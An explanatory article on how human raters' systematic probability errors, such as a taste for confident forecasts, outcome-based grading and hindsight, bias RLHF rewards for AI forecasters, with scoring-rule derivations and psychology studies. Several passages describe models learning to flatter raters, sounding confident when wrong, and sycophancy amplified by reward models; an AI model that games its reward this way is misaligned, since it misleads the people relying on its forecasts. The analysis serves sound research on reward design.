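# How raters' errors about probability bias the rewards used to train AI forecasters

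## Probability forecasts, human raters and training rewards

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall before summer or a 15% chance that a company will miss a debt payment. Meteorologists, economists and political analysts have issued such forecasts for decades, and language models now do too. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's forecasts. The model produces many answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In many training runs, the reward depends on which answers human raters prefer. People misjudge probabilities in regular ways, so a reward based on their preferences may favour forecasts with the same errors.

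### Calibration and discrimination

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution is determined by one number, p, the probability of yes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked a language model typical questions of this kind, such as whether US consumer prices would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in the March 2026 report. The model read only material from before a cutoff date and gave its p. Later news determined the outcome, y, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

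A single outcome cannot show that 70% was the right forecast. If the event happens, that is consistent with a forecast of 70%, but also with 40% or 95%. If it doesn't happen, 70% could still have been right, since that forecast leaves a 30% chance that the event won't happen. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so testing a forecaster takes many questions.

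Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five of the events happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens. Carol sorts the events as Ben does, but says 99% where he says 80% and 1% where he says 20%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ann and Ben are perfectly calibrated, because half of Ann's 50% events happened and 80% of Ben's 80% events did. Carol is not, because only 80% of the events she put at 99% happened. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Ann's forecasts have no discrimination, while Ben's and Carol's have the same amount because they sort the questions identically. Carol's fault is over-extremity, or giving probabilities nearer 0 or 1 than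 one's knowledge supports.

Meteorologists call the tendency to predict extreme values sharpness. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, treats sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, so even wrong forecasts can be sharp. Most raters of AI forecasts read them before the outcomes are known, so they could see that Carol is sharper than Ben but not that she is worse.

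Turtel and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into ten bins by stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. They measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly picked one that did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

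| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| Carol | 99% on five, 1% on five | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.196 | −0.929 |

In practice, ten questions are far too few to test a forecaster's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of five unrelated events, exactly four of them will happen only about 41% of the time. Turtel and colleagues held back 965 questions for their test.

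### The Brier and log scores

The last two columns combine both qualities in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², averaged over questions. When it is used as a training reward, it takes a minus sign. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

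The two scores rank Ann and Carol differently. A 99% forecast that fails incurs a Brier loss of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Its log loss is 4.6, and that loss grows without limit as a failed forecast nears certainty. (Turtel and colleagues kept forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999 in training, which caps the loss at about 6.9.) Two such misses in ten are enough to put Carol behind Ann on the log score, even though Ann knows nothing about the individual questions.

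The Brier score also splits exactly into two parts, calibration and refinement, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends this split to every proper score. Calibration measures how far each stated probability lies from how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. Refinement measures how much outcomes vary among questions that received the same forecast, and it shrinks as discrimination improves. Carol's score of 0.196 is the sum of 0.036 for calibration and 0.160 for refinement, while Ben's score is 0.160, all of it from refinement.

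A Brier score means little without the base rate, the share of events that happen. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models succeed, points out that someone who always states the base rate q will score q(1 − q) in the long run. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would score about 0.204. Their model scored 0.186 before any forecasting training, a fairly modest improvement on a forecast that uses no knowledge of the particular questions.

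### Why honesty is the best policy under these scores

Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the property such a score needs. A scoring rule is proper if stating their true belief gives the forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

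For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let the true chance be q and the report p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². So:

expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster's report does not affect it. The first term is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% raises that to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

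Many reasonable-looking grades lack this property, including the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. If the true chance is 70%, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, compared with only 0.30 for a report of 100%, so a forecaster trained on this grade would learn to round every forecast to 0% or 100%. Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, even when nobody is trying to influence the forecaster.

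A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score on average, but not on every question. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who always says 100% will, on seven questions out of ten, get a better Brier score than one who honestly says 70%. The overconfident forecaster still does worse overall because the penalties on the other three questions are so large. A rater who compared the forecasts one pair at a time and counted wins would therefore choose the overconfident forecaster.

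### From a rater's choice to a reward

A proper score needs an outcome, and most of what language models write has no outcome to check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement instead. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgement of an output becomes training reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and first train it on example answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. The feedback stages then run as follows.

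1. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.
2. A rater chooses the better output. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that they still reduce the answer to a bare choice for training.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each output a single number, r.
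4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher values of r.

The third stage rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a pair of scores into the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If raters choose A over B three times in four, the formula makes A's reward higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice.

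The reward model forecasts the probability that a rater will make a given choice. It is trained with the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does best by predicting the rater's choices accurately, even when the rater is mistaken.

In the fourth stage the algorithm maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

average r − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what they want, and unrestrained optimisation tends to find outputs that score well without being good. With the penalty, an honest probability is no longer guaranteed to be a forecaster's best report, even under a proper score. Turtel and colleagues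 left the penalty out when they trained on real outcomes, reasoning that it makes the model trade forecast quality against closeness to its starting point.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers all training after the base model. Lambert describes post-training as also including training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices. Developers also use language models as raters on a large scale, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference training still depends on a rater's judgement in all these variations, whether the rater is a person or a model.

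### Three ways into a forecaster's reward

Turtel and colleagues computed the reward without raters, using a fixed system that decided the answer to each question from later evidence and did not see the forecast. When raters do take part, they can affect a forecaster's reward in three ways.

A rater can grade the forecast itself. For example, the rater might score two answers, one with a probability of 70% and the other with 90%, or pick the better one. Before the event, the rater can base the grade on little more than their own estimate of the probability and any reasons included in the answers. Afterwards, the rater may know the outcome, which can influence the grade.

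A rater can also supply a probability to use as the target, which may appeal to developers when a question will not be settled for many years. If the rater says 60% and the developer rewards closeness to that figure, the forecaster earns the highest reward by reporting 60%, whatever the true chance is. The squared-error formula is the same, but it uses the rater's belief in place of the outcome.

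A rater can also judge the prose around the number. Someone comparing two long answers about a company's prospects may choose the clearer or more confident one without considering its probability, and the choice still raises the reward for the probability in that answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can earn them better feedback. Judging the prose is probably the most common of the three routes because it can happen in ordinary preference training, without a forecasting project. Lambert describes that training as largely concerned with style.

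### Errors that a model can learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky states the general worry in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The hypothesis that best predicts raters' answers therefore also predicts their errors. A system that learns faithfully from feedback learns a distorted description of what people want, and it correctly predicts higher scores for outputs that lead raters into error.

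Raters' errors can reverse which answer earns the higher reward if they are regular rather than random. If attentive raters prefer a well-calibrated answer to an overconfident one 80% of the time, but a fifth of all choices are coin flips, the calibrated answer still wins 74% of comparisons. Its lead in reward only shrinks from about 1.4 to 1.0. But if raters share a taste for boldness and choose the overconfident answer 60% of the time, the lead reverses, and more raters would only give a more precise measure of the wrong preference. Casper and colleagues give reasons to expect such shared mistakes. Raters often work under time pressure and are paid per example, and common misconceptions and cognitive biases affect many of them at once.

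Yudkowsky goes on to conclude that perfectly maximising the rewards that human operators assign would kill the operators. The worry about forecasts rests on a much weaker claim, that raters make systematic errors about probability and the model learns them in training. The size of the distortion has to be measured in real models, which have had limited training and usually a penalty for drift. The best-known evidence, a graph of GPT-4's calibration, is still disputed.

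Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take a more moderate view of the same problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They write that the biases known from psychology likely affect raters' preferences too, which makes it harder for a reward model to learn what people actually value. The possible biases they list include giving undue weight to what comes first or last, favouring one's own views, agreeing too readily, risk aversion and short-sightedness.

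Their worked example is length. Raters reward informative answers, which tend to be long, and a tired rater may use length as a shortcut, so that the reward model learns to reward length itself. Confidence could play the same part in forecasts, since knowledgeable people often sound sure, although Shah and colleagues do not make that connection. Their list, which they say is not exhaustive, includes no error about probability as such, though they cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article on how people judge uncertain events.

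## How a rater's bias becomes the forecaster's bias

Suppose that, on today's evidence, the true probability that a government falls before summer is q = 0.70. A language model reads the evidence and reports a probability p. Training pushes the model towards the value of p that earns the most reward on average. We can find the effect of a rater's bias by comparing that value with q.

The raters in this example are hypothetical. Each has one fault, modeled by a formula simple enough to solve by hand. Real raters may have several faults or none of these, and only experiments on people can show which faults they have.

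### A rater with a mistaken belief

Suppose a rater who grades the forecast before summer privately puts the chance at 80% and rewards closeness to that figure:

reward = −(p − 0.80)²

A report of 0.80 earns the highest reward, zero, while an honest report of 0.70 earns −0.01, so more training on this reward cannot bring the model back to 0.70.

The error adds a modest (p − q)², or 0.01, to the expected Brier penalty. Someone relying on the forecasts might notice a larger effect, because they would expect such events to fail one time in five when the actual rate is three in ten.

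If raters misjudge only this government, the model learns little that carries over to other questions. But if they generally overestimate the probability of likely events, the model can learn to do the same, even on questions that no rater has seen.

### A rater who likes confidence

Now suppose the rater knows that the chance is 70% but enjoys a firm answer. The reward gains a bonus for distance from one half, and λ sets the size of the bonus:

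reward = −(p − q)² + λ|p − ½|

For reports above one half, the slope of this reward is −2(p − q) + λ. The slope is zero at p = q + λ/2, so with q = 0.70 and λ = 0.2, the best report is 0.80.

| Report | Accuracy term | Confidence bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 90% | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100% | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Even a rater's slight preference for confidence moves the forecast, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the honest report. Exaggerating by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty but 0.002 to the bonus. The final report raises the expected Brier score by λ²/4 over the honest report, or 0.01 here. Doubling λ moves the report to 90% and quadruples that increase.

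Across many questions, this rater makes the model's forecasts too extreme. Events with a 30% chance get forecasts of 20%. For events with an even chance, forecasts of 40% and 60% earn equal rewards, and more than 50% does, so the model stops giving forecasts near the middle. Events with a chance of 90% or more get forecasts of 100%, and the log score gives an infinite loss whenever one of them fails to happen. The forecasts keep most of their discrimination because they stay in the right order except where they bunch at the ends of the scale.

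For reports above one half, the formula rearranges to −(p − 0.80)² + 0.05, which is the reward from the rater with the mistaken belief, plus a constant. No set of choices among such reports could show whether the raters think the chance is 80%, or think it is 70% and prefer confident reports. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The forecaster ends up at 80% either way, but the difference matters for correcting the raters, because better information would fix the mistaken belief but not the preference for confidence.

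### A rater who knows the outcome

A rater who grades after the summer knows whether the government fell, and might simply reward nearness to the outcome:

reward = −|p − outcome|

This reward uses the unsquared gap, or absolute distance, between the forecast and the outcome, and it favours a report of 100% over an honest 70%. If the forecaster reports a probability p that the government will fall, the gap is 1 − p if it falls, which has probability 0.70, and p if it survives, which has probability 0.30. The expected reward is therefore −0.70 + 0.40p, which rises in a straight line from −0.42 at 70% to −0.30 at 100%. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that the best report is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the forecaster's belief is below or above one half.

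A developer who tested absolute distance on honest forecasters would miss this fault, because it ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. An honest forecaster's expected penalty under absolute distance is 2q(1 − q), twice the expected Brier penalty. In the earlier example, Ann's average distance from the outcome is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.32, each twice their Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.16. But Carol, who sorts the events as Ben does and exaggerates, has an average distance of 0.206, which ranks her first.

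Penalising large misses a little more heavily does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Gneiting also derive the forecast of a quantity that has the lowest expected penalty when the penalty is the distance raised to a general power α. Applied to a yes-or-no event, their formula gives a best report whose odds are the true odds raised to the power 1/(α − 1). If the true chance is 70%, the best report is 84% with α = 1.5 and 60% with α = 3. Only α = 2, the Brier score, leaves the forecast at 70%.

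Choosing whichever of two forecasts was nearer the outcome pushes the forecaster in the same direction, because the higher forecast wins whenever the government falls. Forecasts of 71% and 100% beat a forecast of 70% equally often. Comparing Brier scores instead of distances would lead to the same choices, because the smaller distance also has the smaller square.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting something above 90% would raise the first forecaster's chance of winning to 80%, by the same estimate. The paper also describes a real Kaggle contest in 2017 to predict college basketball games.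 The builder of the winning model told Kaggle that the method modelled rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

A reward model trained on such choices inherits the push to certainty. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters' choices depend on something the reward model does not see, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the alternatives. Here, the reward model does not see the outcome. If raters compare reports drawn evenly from 0 to 1, a report of p wins at an average rate of 0.30 + 0.40p, which equals the absolute-distance reward plus one and is highest at p = 1. If the raters had recorded each Brier score instead of picking a winner, a model fitted to the average of those scores would have favoured 70%. Picking a winner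 discards the size of the miss, which is the part of the Brier score that rewards honest reporting.

A rater would encourage honesty better by picking the winner partly at random. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner makes honesty strictly best, and they propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance can be set at one half plus half the difference between their Brier reward and the other's. A forecaster who honestly reports 70% then beats one who reports 100% in 54.5% of draws. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) recommends similar lotteries for tournaments, but warns that forecasters may still exaggerate if they value a high rank more than the prize.

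### More raters remove only the random error

Suppose many raters each reward closeness to their own belief. Their average reward is

−(p − average belief)² − variance of the beliefs

The variance does not depend on p, so the best report is the average belief. If the beliefs average 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, one rater's belief typically misses 80% by 15 points, the average of 100 raters by 1.5, and the average of 10,000 by 0.15. Adding raters shrinks this scatter but leaves the ten-point gap between 80% and the truth.

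Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point in terms of choices. They write about raters whose judgement shifts under distressing working conditions, and their numbers are illustrative, not measured. If a share f of judgements shifts by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. For example, if one judgement in five shifts by 15 points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, however many raters take part.

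When raters work under shared conditions, even the random part of their errors averages out more slowly than it would with the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

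In reinforcement learning, too, a grader's errors can either slow training or push it the wrong way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study graders that mark each answer good or bad. They track J, the rate at which the grader approves good answers minus the rate at which it approves bad ones. If J is positive, errors mainly slow learning. If J is negative, training makes the model steadily worse. They saw the predicted switch at zero when they trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. In the government example, with 70% as the good answer and 100% as the bad one, a rater who picks whichever forecast was nearer the outcome approves the good answer 30% of the time and the bad one 70%, so J is −0.4. If a fifth of the picks were random, J would be −0.32, and the model would still move toward 100%, but more slowly.

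This problem is worse for developers who use language models as raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while preference data from models have low noise and high bias. A model's judgement costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a person's, but collecting more judgements from the same model mostly repeats the same error. The rule is about preference data in general, so it is weak evidence that human raters have little bias about probability.

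### How the reward model picks up the bias

In ordinary preference training, nobody writes down the rater's formula, so the bias can reach the reward model only through the raters' choices. To see that it can, suppose the raters who like confidence, with λ = 0.2, choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Their rewards are multiplied by k = 20, which sets how decisive they are.

When these raters compare forecasts of 80% and 60%, the accuracy terms cancel because both forecasts miss the true chance of 70% by ten points. The bonus for the 80% forecast is higher by 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the raters choose it in 69% of comparisons. Without a preference for confidence, they would choose each forecast half the time. When they compare forecasts of 80% and 70%, the reward for the 80% forecast is higher by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and they choose it in 55% of comparisons.

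Someone who knew the true chance and saw only those two percentages could recover λ:

- 69% implies 0.2kλ = 0.8, so kλ = 4.
- 55% implies 0.1kλ − 0.01k = 0.2, so k = 20 and λ = 0.2.

Training a reward model fits the gap between any two scores to the log-odds of the raters' choices, and those gaps contain λ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows more generally that, with unlimited data and raters whose choices follow the assumed formula, the fitted reward equals the raters' own scores plus a constant. If their choices depart from the formula, the match is only approximate. Actual reward models do seem to contain something like λ. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models give higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer.

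Shapira and colleagues tested the link from reward to behaviour on a different bias, agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they then generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The experiment did not test probability estimates, but it supports the claim that a biased reward leads to biased behaviour.

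*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that skips the reward model but is designed to reach the same ideal solution as RLHF, so λ still affects the forecaster.

### When a bias does no harm

A bias that adds the same amount to every report on a question affects neither the rater's comparisons between reports nor which report is best. A rater who finds elections interesting might give every election forecast an extra half point, which cancels when the rater compares two of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves both facts for any two rewards that differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt. The expected Brier score already includes such an amount, q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. For the same reason, a developer can reward stated confidence with a Brier score and add a point for a correct answer, as long as the point does not depend on the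 confidence.

The amount must be the same for every possible answer. If the model can decline to give a number, a bonus for all numerical forecasts discourages refusals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that a constant added at every step can also change the best behaviour when episodes differ in length. A rater who gives a little credit for each sentence rewards long answers, and if long answers tend to contain bolder forecasts, this also shifts p.

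Random error can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, errors don't change how answers rank by average reward if they are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Errors don't meet these requirements when the rater knows the outcome. The Brier reward is either 0 or −1 for a report of 100%, and either −0.09 or −0.49 for a report of 70%. The size of the swing depends on the report, so the distributions differ, and the same event determines both rewards, so the errors aren't independent.

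### How far the drift penalty holds the forecast back

With the drift penalty in place, the ideal result of training has an exact form:

new share of an answer ∝ starting share × e^(r/β)

Suppose the starting model gives 70% and 80% equally often, and the reward for 80% is higher by 0.2, as it was for the raters who like confidence. With β = 1, the trained model gives 80% in 55% of its answers, which matches the raters' choices. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), training multiplies the odds of an 80% forecast by e², or about 7.4, and the model gives 80% in 88% of its answers, far more often than the raters chose it.

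A more realistic starting model would scatter its reports, for example around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the multiplier on each reward is still 20, the average report after ideal training is as follows.

| Penalty β | Raters who like confidence (λ = 0.2) | Raters who reward nearness to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 72% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 78% | almost 100% |
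| No penalty | 80% | 100% |

The spread of the starting reports matters as much as β. Shapira and colleagues show that, under a strong penalty, the shift in any behaviour is proportional to its covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers. If the starting model always gives the same number, the reward can't shift its reports. If the starting reports had a spread of 2.5 points instead of 5, the raters who like confidence would move the average to only 72% at β = 0.1.

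The penalty pulls the model towards its starting forecast, even if that forecast was wrong. If the model began at 60% and received an unbiased reward, the same penalty of 0.1 would stop it at 65%, halfway to the correct answer of 70%. Strengthening the penalty to limit the effect of raters' errors therefore also limits the effect of their corrections.

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026. But *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason using checkable answers, drops it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point. Turtel and colleagues could also leave it out without encouraging exaggerated forecasts, because a proper score on real outcomes is highest on average when the model reports the probability it believes. If the penalty were dropped while training on raters' choices, the forecaster would learn the raters'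 full bias.

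## Experiments on how people judge probabilities and grade forecasters

The hypothetical raters in the last section either held a mistaken belief or graded forecasts by a poor standard, such as how confident the forecasts sounded. Psychologists have tested people for both kinds of error since the 1970s, often using students or online workers who judged stock tips, ball games or court testimony. A developer can learn from these experiments which errors to plan for, but not how large they would be in a rater who compares two chatbot answers.

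### Errors in people's own probabilities

Some of the best evidence on over-extremity comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's 2012 presidential election. They compared the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

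On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 points (the paper's abstract gives 3%). A review of earlier research had put the gap at about 9 points. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The gaps below come from unrounded figures.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
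|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Forecasters' errors were larger than average at the top of the scale. They said they were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

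Ordinary raters will probably do worse than these forecasters, most of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate and spent several hours a week on the questions. The forecasters also knew they would receive Brier scores and saw those scores regularly. Recruiting self-described experts might not help, because forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had little relation to their calibration. A developer can measure the over-extremity of its own annotators' estimates and recalibrate them.

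People also neglect base rates. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. One group read that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group read the reverse. Their average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should be (70/30)², or about 5.4, times the first group's, so if the first group answers 50%, the second should answer about 84%. When participants had no sketch, they used the base rates correctly. A rater who reads a vivid account of a cabinet in crisis might similarly neglect how rarely governments fall in any given season.

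People tend to be more optimistic about their own projects than about other people's. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. In the same series of studies, people did not underestimate how long others would take. A rater grading a forecast about a stranger's project should therefore be less prone to this error than one with a personal stake in the result.

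Training can reduce errors of this kind, as the tournament showed for overly extreme probabilities, but a rater whose own estimate is good may still grade other people's forecasts badly.

### A preference for the more extreme adviser

Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters*, proposed that people who use forecasts prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested this in three experiments.

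College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated. The other always predicted the same direction as the first, but with 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80% where the first said 65%. The students also saw whether each stock rose. Both advisers predicted the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks.

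In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the second and third, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made, although the two advisers had made the same number. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, in which people take a forecaster's confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

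The students could have reached the same preference without this heuristic. A student who counted how often each adviser's number was nearer the outcome would have favoured the overconfident adviser by 18 to 6, because that adviser was nearer on the 18 stocks where both gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance. A Brier score could easily favour the other adviser. If the overconfident adviser had said 90% every time and the other 75%, their average penalties would have been 0.210 and 0.188. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that Price and Stone raised a similar explanation, that the overconfident adviser's judgements were easier to tell apart.

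The two explanations have different consequences for developers because raters can count wins only when they grade after the event, while the confidence heuristic can affect raters at any time.

More recent research suggests why people might count wins instead of considering the size of each error. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) summarises 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of how people make and judge predictions. Participants' satisfaction fell sharply between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, and much less as the error grew further. Under the Brier score, by contrast, each extra point of error adds more to the penalty than the one before.

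If people judge probabilities this way too, they will reward exaggeration heavily. Suppose a rater's penalty grows with the square root of the distance between the forecast and the outcome. When the true chance is 70%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.63, while a report of 100% has one of only 0.30. Dietvorst's participants predicted quantities, such as values drawn from a known distribution, so it is only a guess that people judge forecasts of yes-or-no events the same way.

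### Higher forecasts seem more trustworthy

A 30% chance that team A wins a two-team game is also a 70% chance that team B wins, so the two forecasts deserve the same trust. Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince found that people trust the 70% forecast more. In their eight studies, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), participants read forecasts about basketball games, share prices and whether a book would find a publisher. They judged a forecaster who said 70% instead of 30% to be more confident and trustworthy, assumed that the forecast was based on more research, and expected it to be more accurate.

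The paper's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence*, attributes the result to what people pay attention to. People focus on the event named in the forecast and ignore its complement, so they read a low probability as a lack of confidence in the forecast, when it expresses confidence that the event won't happen.

This differs from a taste for extreme numbers, which would favour 10% as much as 90%. A simple formula for such a rater adds a bonus in proportion to the forecast itself:

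reward = −(p − q)² + μp

When the true chance is q, the best report is p = q + μ/2. With μ = 0.2, every forecast rises by ten percentage points, except those already near 100%. If a government has a 70% chance of falling, the model reports 80%. If the question is instead whether the government will survive, the true chance is 30% and the model reports 40%, so the two answers add up to 120%.

Developers could look for this bias by asking a model both versions of each question and checking whether the answers add up to more than 100%. They could also reduce it in training by showing raters half the questions in each form, though that would only balance the errors across questions. The experiments do not give a value for μ, and a rater who already has a firm estimate may be less impressed by a high number.

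### Grading after the event

Raters who know the outcome may also misremember how likely the event seemed beforehand (hindsight bias), and they may grade the forecaster by the result instead of by what was knowable at the time (outcome bias).

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and gave probabilities for four possible endings. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory about 34% on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%, although Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the same account. The effect persisted when he asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

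However, hindsight doesn't necessarily bias a forecaster's training. Suppose a rater's memory of the probability moves a third of the way towards whatever happened, roughly the size of the shift for the British victory. A rater who gave the government a 70% chance of falling will remember 80% if it falls and about 47% if it survives. If 70% was correct, the remembered figure averages 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 47%, or 70%. A forecaster penalised by the squared distance between its report and the remembered figure therefore still does best by reporting 70%. If the rater had mistakenly estimated 80%, hindsight would lower the average remembered figure to about 77%, which is closer to the correct probability. Real shifts are less regular, so the errors would cancel only approximately.

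The errors don't cancel if the rater only picks the better of two forecasts. If a government falls, a rater who had put the chance of that at 70% will, with hindsight, choose a forecast of 80% over one of 70%.

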